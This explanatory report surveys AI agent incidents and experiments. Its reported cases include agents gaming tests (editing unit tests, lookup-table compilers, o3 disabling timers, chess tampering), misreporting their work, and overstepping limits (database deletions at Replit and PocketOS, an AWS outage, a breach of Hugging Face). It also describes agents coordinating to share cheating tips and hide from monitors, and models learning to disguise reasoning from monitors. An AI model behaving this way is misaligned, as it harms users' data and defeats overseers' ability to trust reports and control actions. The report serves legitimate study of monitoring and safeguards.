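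These figures assume that the agents' chances are independent, but Bouke warns that a common model or environment can correlate separate runs even when no channel connects them. Messages may also change how readily each agent oversteps its limits or stops, so 1,200 communicating agents may not behave like one agent with 1,200 times as many attempts. Bouke treats that equivalence as a hypothesis to test.

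OpenAI's records contain examples of both changes. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. Some agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left. A few took destructive steps to stop others from transferring private data. The group was not especially well organised, and one agent complained in a post that others were blocking its work and ignoring requests to pause.

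Individual agents had reached the internet without permission before the attack, so investigators should record both this overreach and the interaction effect. Tasks the agents could not solve probably contributed a good deal to the overreach. Separate experiments have examined this link.

The clearest early sign came from the shared service rather than any single run, when the service crashed on 4 July under the agents' combined activity. An OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the crash did not understand that agents were communicating. Engineers closed one security hole and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board. The company then resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. OpenAI's security alert did not come until 19 July, several days after the break-in.

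OpenAI had programs that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. It says the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the programs using what it learned from this incident, so this incident is an easier test than a new one would be. Under its new rules, staff must pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alerts are false. The rules also clarify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

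### High prices without an agreement

Agents can also produce a joint result without exchanging messages. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) describes an experiment in which simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and adjusted their prices by trial and error to raise their own profits. They ended up charging well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded with cuts of its own, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

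Such restraint is profitable when retaliation costs a seller more than it gains by undercutting. For example, two market stalls might each earn $100 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $180 that day, but once its rival retaliates, both earn only $40 a day. The first stall gains $80 and then loses $60 a day, so after two days of retaliation it is worse off than if it had left its price alone. A program that has been through this often enough can learn to keep its price high without representing an agreement, or even the existence of a competitor.

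The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, and a real market would rarely stay unchanged for that long. Language models appear to need far fewer. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had models set prices, and the models reached high prices within a few hundred rounds. Small differences in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

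Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found similar results for simulated share traders in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Some of their programs learned to punish a rival that traded too aggressively. In noisier markets, the programs all came to trade too cautiously after early losses because they learned in the same way. These simulations have few competitors and stable rules, so they show that such behaviour is possible but give little evidence of how common it is in shops or on exchanges.

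Monitoring messages would not catch this harm, because the programs send none, and a steadily high price would not trip a circuit breaker. Whoever runs the marketplace could compare prices with costs, or lower one price as an experiment and watch whether the others retaliate. They could also make undercutting more profitable by sending more customers to the cheaper seller. If undercutting earned the stall $300 on the first day instead of $180, its rival would have to retaliate for four days to wipe out the gain. A seller who never meant to fix prices may still like the profits and not want a remedy, so sellers are a poor choice to watch for this kind of harm.

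### Totals, pauses and restarts

Agents that look normal one by one can add up to something abnormal. Take 100 trading programs, each of which changes its holdings by a random amount every minute, with a standard deviation of $1 million. If ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the standard deviation of their combined change, in millions of dollars, is

√(100 × (1 + 99ρ))

Suppose the change in each of 100 programs has a standard deviation of $1 million per minute. The standard deviation of their combined change is $10 million if the programs are uncorrelated, $33 million at a correlation of 0.1, and $100 million if they all move together. A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to spot by comparing two programs, and each program's own record looks the same in all three cases. An alarm on combined changes of more than $40 million would go off about once in 16,000 minutes if the programs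 were independent, but in more than one minute out of five at a correlation of 0.1. The alarm only works if someone collects the figures from all 100 programs.

The natural place to collect them is the venue the agents share, such as an exchange, a marketplace or an internal server. The venue's operator should also be able to pause all the agents at once. A firm can stop its own program, but in a falling market a firm that stops buying makes the fall worse. When the exchange pauses everyone, no firm falls behind its competitors by waiting. But a general pause also interrupts agents that have done nothing wrong, and a venue that earns money from every trade may hesitate to use it, so it is better to set the conditions for a pause in advance.

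Delay gives people time to notice a problem but does not remove its cause. The booksellers' programs changed their prices about once a day, and the price still reached $23 million. Agents built on different models are less likely to make the same mistake at the same moment, which would have helped Dou and colleagues' timid traders. But variety did not prevent the booksellers' loop, which arose from the combination of their programs' different rules.

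Restarting a system needs as much planning as stopping it. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend pausing trading briefly and then holding an auction, in which the exchange collects orders before trading resumes so that buyers and sellers return together. AWS brought its servers back by limiting incoming work. OpenAI could have resumed its tests with a few agents and watched the shared service for new messages before admitting the rest.

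### When agents meet on the open internet

All of this assumes that somebody runs the venue and can stop the agents using it. Another group of OpenAI's agents met on DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming that anyone could edit. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports findings by the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, that the agents used the wiki for roughly two months to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors, and made more than 15,000 edits.

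The wiki's moderators noticed and began deleting the pages in June. One agent then posted a way for the others to find a backup page, and the activity continued. It stopped abruptly after the site received visits from web addresses connected with OpenAI. The researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down. The timing fits, but OpenAI has not said when it learned of the activity.

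The moderators controlled the wiki but could not stop the agents. They could have closed it to all editing, but that would also have shut out human contributors and left the agents free to look for another site. OpenAI, which did not run the wiki, could stop the agents but apparently took weeks to act. If the agents had belonged to ten companies, the moderators would have had to find and persuade all ten, and any company that refused could have kept the exchange going.

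A verifiable label on each agent, naming its operator and a contact who can stop it, would be a partial remedy. About half of the accounts on DseWiki had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name, and a moderator can't learn from it whom to call. Labels would not give anyone the power to pause a whole group of agents, but they would make it quicker to find the people who can each stop part of it.

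Reporting laws work too slowly to take its place. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe ones within two days. In the July attack, OpenAI's agents controlled several of Hugging Face's computer clusters about two days after finding their first usable passwords there.

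## Experiments: meeting the instruction and missing its purpose

Accident investigators have produced little evidence about specification gaming, in which an agent meets its literal goal but defeats the purpose behind it. Investigators start from visible harm, but a gamed task usually looks like success because the tests pass and the score rises. An investigator who does find a case must also reconstruct what the operator wanted. Experimenters avoid both difficulties by writing down the goal and its purpose before the agent starts.

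Some evidence comes from ordinary use. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) surveys reward hacking, which largely overlaps with specification gaming, and cites a study of real coding sessions by the research group Transluce. The study found that agents overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work at high rates, and it rated nearly 2% of the transcripts severe. But a transcript seldom records everything the user wanted, so reviewers can recognise a false claim more easily than a program that passes its tests but does the wrong thing.

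In a boat-racing game, an agent circled to collect points and never finished the race. A simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball so that the person judging it thought it had grasped the ball. In 1998, a program that evolved ways of landing an aircraft found a braking force so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded the force as zero, which earned a perfect score. None of these early programs could understand what its designers wanted. Current language models can usually describe the purpose of a task, but some still act in ways that defeat it.

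### Tests that contradict the task

A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code and checks its output. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the unit tests in two sets of coding tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. One task asks for a function that counts the numbers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. For the range 10 to 20 and a divisor of 3, the right answer is 2 (12 and 18), but the altered test expects 3. The instructions told agents to follow the task, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong. Because the altered tests contradict the task, any agent that passes them must have taken a shortcut.

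OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible versions of tasks from real software projects when one test had a wrong expected answer, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote a value that compared as equal to anything, or a function that counted its own calls and returned a different answer the second time. Because these tasks have no honest solution, the rates don't show how often GPT-5 cheated in everyday work.

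Zhong and colleagues then tried to lower the rates. The instructions called for the agent to stop, but in the original setup the run continued for a fixed number of turns even if it did. When agents could end the run at once by flagging the task for a person, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

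Hiding the tests cut cheating to near zero, but agents also completed fewer solvable tasks, presumably because they could no longer check their work. They completed more of these tasks when they could read the tests but not change them than when the tests were hidden. Read-only access stopped agents from cheating by editing the tests, but not from writing special cases to match the expected answers.

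Stricter wording lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on short programming problems, but only from 66% to 54% on tasks from real projects. With the stricter wording, o3 still cheated on 33% of the short problems.

### The gap between visible and hidden tests

Most real tasks are possible, and the tests are incomplete rather than wrong. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own. Hidden tests combined the same features, as the written specification required. The measure is

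gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gaps varied widely. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

The most blatant case involved a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

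Deliberate exploits of this kind were rare. More often, agents built parts that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its features could not share information. Zhao and colleagues count any case where the visible score exceeds the hidden score as reward hacking, which is too broad if the term implies that the agent looked for a flaw. Either way, an operator who relied on the visible tests would have accepted the database.

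The gap also appeared in another compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. That compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. In nearly all the failures, it accepted invalid programs, which the standard suite did not test for.

Adding visible tests of combined features narrowed the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

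### How choosing the best score misleads

A high score can disappoint even if no agent has cheated. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus a random error, and the two are independent, follow a bell curve and vary equally. Then

expected quality above average = score above average × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. With equal variances the fraction is one half. A candidate chosen for standing 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better, and luck supplied the other 5. If the operator tests it again with a fresh error, the expected score is 5 above average. Some drop on a second test is therefore normal and does not show that the agent gamed the first one.

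This regression towards the average is fairly harmless, because choosing a higher score still brings higher quality on average, unless some candidates exploit a flaw in the test. Suppose quality and error each have a standard deviation of 5 points, and one candidate in 100 finds a flaw that puts its score 40 points above average while its true quality is 30 points below. The operator picks the candidate with the highest score.

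| Candidates tried | Quality of the winner if errors are random | Chance that at least one exploits the flaw | Average quality of the winner with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | −0.3 |
| 10 | +5.4 | 10% | +2.1 |
| 100 | +8.9 | 63% | −15.8 |
| 1,000 | +11.5 | Over 99.9% | −30 |

When scores contain random errors, a longer search helps, though less than the scores suggest. It eventually does harm if the scoring has an exploitable flaw. The operator sees the score climb in both cases. The lookup-table compiler won by exploiting such a flaw. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search program discarded it for the lookup-table compiler, which scored 97%.

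In an earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors, and the researchers checked whether the improvement carried over to the larger systems that use those programs. The gap between the share of tasks that improved on the visible measure and the share that really improved grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100.

An agent can also look for the flaw deliberately instead of relying on a one-in-100 accident. Even the first candidate may then be dangerous.

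### What newer models do

Several of o3's exploits were of that kind. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast program. o3's program found the answer that the scoring system had already computed, returned it, and disabled the timing mechanism. When METR's researchers then asked o3 whether this plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" in all ten trials.

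Telling o3 not to cheat hardly helped. On one task, it planned an exploit in 80% of 20 runs. The rate was still 80% when the prompt included "Please do not cheat". It was 95% when the prompt asked o3 to use only methods the designer had probably intended. The difference is only three runs, so the rise may be chance, but 20 runs are enough to show that the request did not solve the problem.

The rate also depends heavily on the task. METR found that o3 exploited the test in 0.7% of runs on one broad set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another. The model could see the whole scoring function in the second set, though those tasks may also have been harder. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers internal models at four AI companies, also concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish them or to appear to have finished them.

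This also happens outside coding. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against a program they could not beat. One model, o3, won no games fairly and tampered with the game environment in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board.

In Anthropic's tests of 2026 models, summarised in *Reward Hacking*, prompts against cheating were more effective with Claude Mythos Preview than with Claude Opus 4.6. On impossible coding problems, such a prompt lowered Mythos Preview's cheating rate from 37.5% to 20%, and Opus 4.6's from 45% to 37.5%. On impossible tasks that required operating a computer's graphical interface, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8% with the prompt, but Opus 4.6's rate rose.

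The coding company Cursor had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a coding benchmark. According to Rogero, the reviewing model judged that Opus had retrieved a known fix in 63% of the successful solutions. Looking up a fix defeats the purpose of testing whether a model can derive it, though an employer may want a working programmer to do the same thing.

Gaming can also make measurements of a model's abilities unreliable. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured in human working hours, that the model completes 50% of the time. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with that setup. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of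 error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

Researchers disagree about whether more capable models game their tests more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally do, except for Claude models, while Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models. The experiments measure different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement. An impossible test shows whether an agent will take a shortcut when nothing else works. SpecBench's gap also includes honest failures to build a large system, which are less common in stronger models.

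### Weapons, trading programs and robots

The best-known military example never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator when the operator vetoed a strike. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the vetoes. Hamilton later said he "mis-spoke", that this was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run such a test.

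The story illustrates a weakness in penalising one bad act at a time, but it is not evidence of how drones behave. There are very few documented cases of a weapon meeting its stated goal in a way its designers didn't intend, and military secrecy makes it hard to tell whether such cases are rare or just unpublished.

There are few documented cases in trading either. The selling program in the 2010 flash crash comes close, because its owner wanted protection from losses, but it kept to its volume target while prices collapsed. However, it followed a fixed rule and did not search for a loophole. The robot hand and the aircraft landing were both simulations. A physical robot can't exploit an error in a simulator's arithmetic, and it usually makes far fewer attempts, but it could still learn movements that only look successful from a badly placed camera.

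A clearer example outside coding comes from medicine. Rogero cites a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of models trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays. The models had learned to identify scans from hospitals with more pneumonia patients, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. They had learned only from labelled examples, not from rewards for trial and error, so a measure that stands in for the real aim can be enough to cause the problem.

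### Checks outside the agent's goal

A monitor cannot detect this type of action by tracking the score that the agent is gaming. If an agent frees disk space by deleting the largest files, a display of free space shows steady improvement. The operator therefore has no reason to use a kill switch, however fast it is, and the damage continues until somebody needs one of the files. The monitor has to measure something the agent is not trying to improve, such as how many of the deleted files a colleague had opened that month.

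A second AI model can monitor the agent's work, but it catches only some of the cheating. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short problems and 42% to 65% on larger projects. One monitor accepted an agent's explanation that it had kept an outdated setting for "backward compatibility", although the task was to stop using that setting.

Asking the agent to review itself is even less dependable. In the earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, a self-review after each apparent improvement lowered the share of gamed graphics tasks from 78.5% to 59.1%, but raised the share of gamed problems in an optimisation set from 44.1% to 64.8%.

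People can also audit a random sample of finished work. If 2% of jobs contain a severe case and a reviewer recognises half of those, an audit of 100 jobs finds at least one about 63% of the time. The operator then knows there is a problem, but not which of the unaudited jobs share it. If a job could do serious harm, somebody should check the result against its purpose before anyone uses it.

Letting the agent give up complements these checks. Suppose training gives an agent 1 point for work that passes, 0.2 for admitting that it can't do the job, and nothing for work that fails. If a hidden check catches half of all cheats, cheating scores 0.5 on average, which is more than giving up. If the check catches nine in ten, cheating scores only 0.1, which is less. The agent would also learn to abandon jobs on which its chance of succeeding honestly is below 20%, so a larger reward for giving up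 would lead it to abandon more jobs that it could sometimes do.

In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, the option to flag a task only slightly reduced performance on the solvable tasks. Bouke models giving up as an outcome that competes with success and overreach, and found that only 26 of 102 agent evaluations counted safe stopping as a separate outcome.

### Worn-out checks and concealed cheating

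Hidden checks become less reliable the more they are used. If a worthless program has a 5% chance of passing a hidden check by luck, and the agent may submit 20 different versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Reliability also falls, though more slowly, when developers keep whichever version of an agent does best on the hidden check, because this selects for passing that check. Operators can limit the number of submissions, replace the tests regularly, and keep a final set of tests that nobody uses to choose between versions.

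An agent may also find the hidden tests. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden test suite. The tests therefore need to run where the agent's code can't read them or send anything back. They also cost money to write and renew, so they are easier to justify for a payment system than for a weekend project.

Punishing an agent whenever a monitor catches it cheating can also reduce alarms more than it reduces cheating. Suppose 1,000 runs contain 90 blatant cheats and 10 subtle ones, and the monitor catches 90% of the blatant cheats and 10% of the subtle ones, for 82 correct alarms. If training then cuts the blatant cheats to 5 but raises the subtle ones to 40, the monitor raises only 8 or 9 correct alarms. Alarms have fallen by about 90% but cheating by only 55%, and most of the remaining cheats are hard to detect.

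The numbers are invented, but the effect has some experimental support. Rogero cites work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in which models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning could learn to disguise that reasoning and keep cheating. METR recommends using the monitor to find the flaw and then repairing the scoring function, instead of penalising the model. Repairing the function is slower, and developers can repair only the flaws they find. They can also keep one monitor out of training so that its alarms remain a useful sign of cheating.

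A drop in observed cheating is therefore hard to interpret. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The models may have improved, but METR had warned in June that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could make it more worried, because models might have learned to evade detection. METR found Sol's fairly open cheating reassuring in one respect, since it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also reveal worse tendencies.

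An experiment at Anthropic shows how an ordinary audit could miss the problem. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 tasks that they knew it could game. The model learned to pursue high scores by harmful means, yet it appeared well behaved in evaluations with no clear grader or no reward for misbehaving. The researchers deliberately left the flaws in place, so the result does not show that released models behave this way, but it does mean that an audit should include tasks with a visible score and an easy way to cheat.

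## Incident audits and experiments: exceeding delegated authority

An agent that overreaches does something nobody authorised, but unlike one that games its specification, it may still serve the purpose of its task well. Suppose an office assistant has to find a room for a client meeting on Tuesday. Every room is full, so it cancels another team's booking. It has read the calendar correctly, the request is an hour old, and the client does need a room. Its only error is cancelling a booking it had no authority to cancel.

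Calling this overreach requires knowing what the agent was allowed to do, and people may disagree about that. Bouke counts as overreach any action aimed at something outside the set of actions that the operator or the environment allows, whatever the agent intended. Wang and colleagues use the term "boundary violation" for an agent acting beyond what users understood they had delegated. A set of allowed actions is easier to compare with a log, but the user's understanding also covers the common case where nobody wrote down the limits, as with the office assistant, whose manager never thought to forbid cancelling other people's meetings.

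### Three cases from ordinary use

Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from plain-language requests. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had spent nine days building an app with it. The agent then deleted the live database, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. The database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. According to SaaStr, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters.

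The freeze existed only as a written instruction to the agent, because Replit offered no way to enforce one. The app also used a single database for testing and live data, which SaaStr had not realised. After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but he recovered it himself. SaaStr calls the false statement an attempt at concealment, though its own account also gives a more ordinary explanation, that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on restoring data.

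SaaStr is the injured customer, but Replit does not dispute the main facts. Fortune (2025) quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirming that the agent deleted production data and calling this "unacceptable". The agent's much-quoted statement that it had panicked is far weaker evidence, because a language model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. Anthropic had to withdraw conclusions it had based on Claude's statements about itself.

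In April 2026 a coding agent called Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) relays the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent ran into a credentials problem during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting the database, which took nine seconds. A rule reportedly barred it from destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission. The outage lasted 30 hours.

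Crane also said that the deletion destroyed the backups, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway, which hosted the database, disagrees. Its account, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, is that the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer, but Railway kept separate copies elsewhere and recovered all the data.

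Abdelwahab concedes that the agent used a stored credential that gave access to everything in the Railway account. Narrower credentials existed, but Railway's set-up process made the broadest one the easiest to create. Abdelwahab also concedes that a person who deleted a database through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the decision, while the route the agent used deleted it immediately. These admissions are fairly strong evidence, since Railway had a clear incentive to blame only the agent. It remains unclear whether the agent had identified the data as live. Abdelwahab thinks agents often confuse live systems with test systems, and if that happened here, investigators should record a misidentification as well as the overreach.

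The evidence about Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, is the most contested. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported, citing four unnamed sources, that Kiro had caused a 13-hour AWS outage in December 2025 by deciding to "delete and recreate the environment". Wang and colleagues, retelling the case, add that Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems.

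Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage affected one service, which shows customers their costs, in one of 39 regions. It also said the same problem could have occurred with any tool or by hand. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. According to GeekWire, the newspaper had blamed AI tools for at least two outages. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but it had earlier said only that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing" service.

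Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the logs, but the two sides disagree less than they appear to. The outage required both a command from Kiro and enough access for that command to work. The newspaper's sources explain why Kiro issued the command, and Amazon says it worked because the engineer had too much access.

### Taking the limits away

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, varied those two ingredients separately. The researchers, who work at the Chinese company Tencent, built a simulated workplace in which agents do ordinary jobs such as sorting a mailbox or moving a dataset. Every job had an authorised way to finish and a limit on what the agent could do, such as a ban on deleting messages. The researchers then switched three conditions on or off:

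- Pressure: the agent faced a deadline or some other urgent demand.
- Degraded limits: a summary replaced the agent's working history, keeping the task and leaving out the limit.
- Opportunity: the agent had a tool that could break the limit.

Five models each did six jobs five times under each of the eight combinations, for a total of 1,200 runs. A run counted as a loss of control only if the forbidden action took effect in the simulation. The table combines the runs with and without pressure, so each figure is based on 300 runs.

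| | No forbidden tool available | Forbidden tool available |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in view | 0% | 9.33% |
| Limit missing | 0% | 55% |

The experiment's design almost guarantees the zeros, because an agent can hardly break a limit without the means to do so. The informative comparison is between 9.33% and 55%. Pressure had a smaller effect. With the limit missing and the tool available, it raised the rate from 49.3% to 60.7%, though the rate fell slightly for one of the five models.

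Ying and colleagues repeated the worst combination on ten new jobs, and 62% of 250 runs ended in a loss of control. The rate ranged from 30% for the most careful model to 92% for the least careful. When they put the limits back and changed nothing else, none of 250 runs ended in a loss of control. The true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, and on the six original jobs agents broke a visible limit in 28 of 300 runs.

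Those 28 runs are the clearest overreach in the study, because the agents could still read the rule they broke. In the other 165 runs, the agents broke a rule they could no longer read. For those runs, investigators should also record the loss of the rule as a cause, as in the OpenClaw mailbox case.

Ying and colleagues also tested whether shortening an agent's history is harmful in itself. On four jobs, agents given a summary that kept the limits never broke them in 100 runs, while agents given a summary without the limits broke them in 87% of runs. The researchers had chosen these jobs for their high violation rates and removed the limits on purpose, so the 87% doesn't measure how often ordinary software drops a limit. As a simple remedy, they propose keeping the limits in a part of the agent's memory that the software never summarises.

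### Requests that leave the limits unsaid

Tencent's simulated operators wrote down their limits, but ordinary users often don't, so the agent has to infer them. In an example from *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for one restricted account on a computer, and the agent loosens the login rules for the entire machine. The user hadn't told it to leave the other accounts alone, but few people would read the request as permission to change them.

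Jones and colleagues studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. They took 66 harmless tasks from a standard test and had language models reword them into 361 variants. The variants could be vaguer than the originals but had to remain realistic and harmless. An agent then carried out each variant. If the agent did no harm, a model reworded the request again, up to ten times. The researchers were looking for cases in which the agent worked towards the harmful result, so they did not count slips such as clicking "delete" instead of "save".

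| Agent | Variants that led to harm, operating-system tasks | Variants that led to harm, tasks using several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Operator (OpenAI) | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0% | 86.7% |

For Haiku and Operator, the researchers kept only tasks whose original wording had led to no harm in five trial runs. They did not apply this filter to Opus, the more capable Claude model, which they tested on a random sample of 120 variants. Its higher figures therefore don't show that greater capability makes agents more harmful. An automatic evaluator rated about a tenth of Haiku's variants as causing high or critical harm.

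These percentages are much higher than the rate a user should expect, because the researchers were searching for failures. If each wording had a 10% chance of leading to harm, ten wordings would produce at least one harmful run 65% of the time. Most of the variants that led to harm did so only after being reworded. The evaluator also flagged harm too often. When people checked a selection of its positive findings, they agreed with 79.5%.

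A separate test suggests that agents other than those used in the search share the weakness. Jones and colleagues gave seven other agents 117 of the human-verified wordings, three times each. Depending on the agent, between 35% and 54% of the wordings led to harm at least once. A typical trigger was a vague request to clean something up, which led agents to delete far more than the user meant. A careful employee given the same request would probably keep whatever looked valuable and ask. Agents don't yet do this reliably, so an operator who cares about a limit has to state it and, where possible, make the system enforce it.

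### A model of repeated attempts

Both experiments report how many runs, or how many requests, ended in harm. But a run can contain dozens of attempts, and an agent that keeps trying has more opportunities to overstep. Bouke's model describes what can happen at each attempt while the run is still going:

- With probability *s*, the agent completes the task within its authority.
- With probability *g*, it stops safely, by declaring the task impossible or handing it to a person.
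- With probability *e*, it escapes, meaning that an unauthorised action takes effect.
- With probability *d*, a monitor ends the run.
- Otherwise the run continues, possibly after a blocked attempt to overstep.

An escape requires the agent to try something unauthorised and the environment to let it through. If *a* is the probability that the agent tries, and *b* the probability that a try succeeds, then

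e = a × b

Amazon's defence of Kiro concerns *b*, and the newspaper's report concerns *a*. Few experiments measure the two separately. Bouke cites one in which agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%, so the environment stopped about half. In another, agents tried in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three. The agents in the second experiment would look much safer if judged only by results, although they attempted prohibited actions at least as often.

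The separation is also limited because what an agent tries depends partly on what it can access and what has already been blocked. An operator therefore cannot assume that *a* will be the same in a different system.

Let *h* = *s* + *g* + *e* + *d*, the probability that the run ends at a given attempt. To escape at attempt *t*, the run must survive the *t* − 1 attempts before it, which has probability (1 − h)^(t − 1), and then escape. If the probabilities stay constant, adding up the first *K* attempts gives

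escape within K attempts = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

The fraction e/h is the share of endings that are escapes. The bracket is the probability that the run has ended by attempt *K*.

In a hypothetical task, the agent cannot succeed by any authorised means, so *s* is zero. There is no monitor, and each attempt has a 1% chance of escape.

| Agent and environment | Escape within 100 attempts | Escape if attempts are unlimited |
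|---|---|---|
| The agent never stops | 63% | Certain |
| It never stops, but better isolation halves *b* | 39% | Certain |
| It has a 9% chance of stopping at each attempt | 10% | 10% |
| It has that chance of stopping, and isolation halves *b* | 5% | 5% |

If an agent never gives up, halving *b* only delays the risk, which is back at 63% after 200 attempts. The chance of stopping is more effective here because it gives the run another way to end. A monitor with a 9% chance of ending the run at each attempt would be equally effective.

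Operators can also start from the risk they are willing to accept. If they will accept a probability *ε* of escape, and *ε* is less than e/h, the largest safe number of attempts is

K = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h)

rounded down. For the agent that never stops, a 5% limit on the risk allows five attempts. For the agent with a 9% chance of stopping, it allows only six, because few runs have stopped that early. At a tolerance of 10%, the agent that stops needs no cap at all, while the one that doesn't can have only ten attempts.

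Several copies bring the risk back up: with ten independent agents at 10% each, the chance that at least one escapes is 65%.

These calculations assume that the chance of escape is the same at every attempt, which may not be true of real agents. An agent might try the obvious authorised routes first, so that its chance of escape is 0.1% at each of the first 90 attempts and 8.7% at each of the last ten. Over 100 attempts it escapes 63% of the time, the same as an agent with a steady 1% chance. Yet a cap of 50 attempts lowers the risk to 5% for this agent and only to 39% for the steady one. An operator cannot tell which agent they have from a published escape rate at 100 attempts. An agent may also behave differently if it knows its cap, so a rate measured under one cap may not hold under another.

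### What the published record contains

Bouke reviewed 22 incidents and 102 evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026 to check whether published evidence provides the numbers needed for the model. No evaluation reported all of these numbers. Of the 102, 87 recorded an unauthorised effect or a violated specification, but only 20 counted both that and safe stopping as separate outcomes. In 79, an agent that ran out of attempts looked the same as one that failed. Only 11 clearly scored blocked attempts separately from successful ones, and nobody can estimate *a* and *b* without those separate scores.

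The incident reports contain more information about behaviour, but it cannot be used to estimate probabilities. In 13 of the 22 incidents, the agent carried on when it could have stopped or asked; five reports do not mention stopping. Six tasks were impossible within the authorised limits, and for nine others, this is unclear from the reports. In 19 incidents, an environment that should have been isolated had an open connection to the outside. The list consists mostly of accidents in developers' own tests and does not include PocketOS or Kiro. Replit's deletion is the only case from ordinary use.

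According to OpenAI's report on the agents that shared a message board, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in that evaluation, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as one of the other 700.

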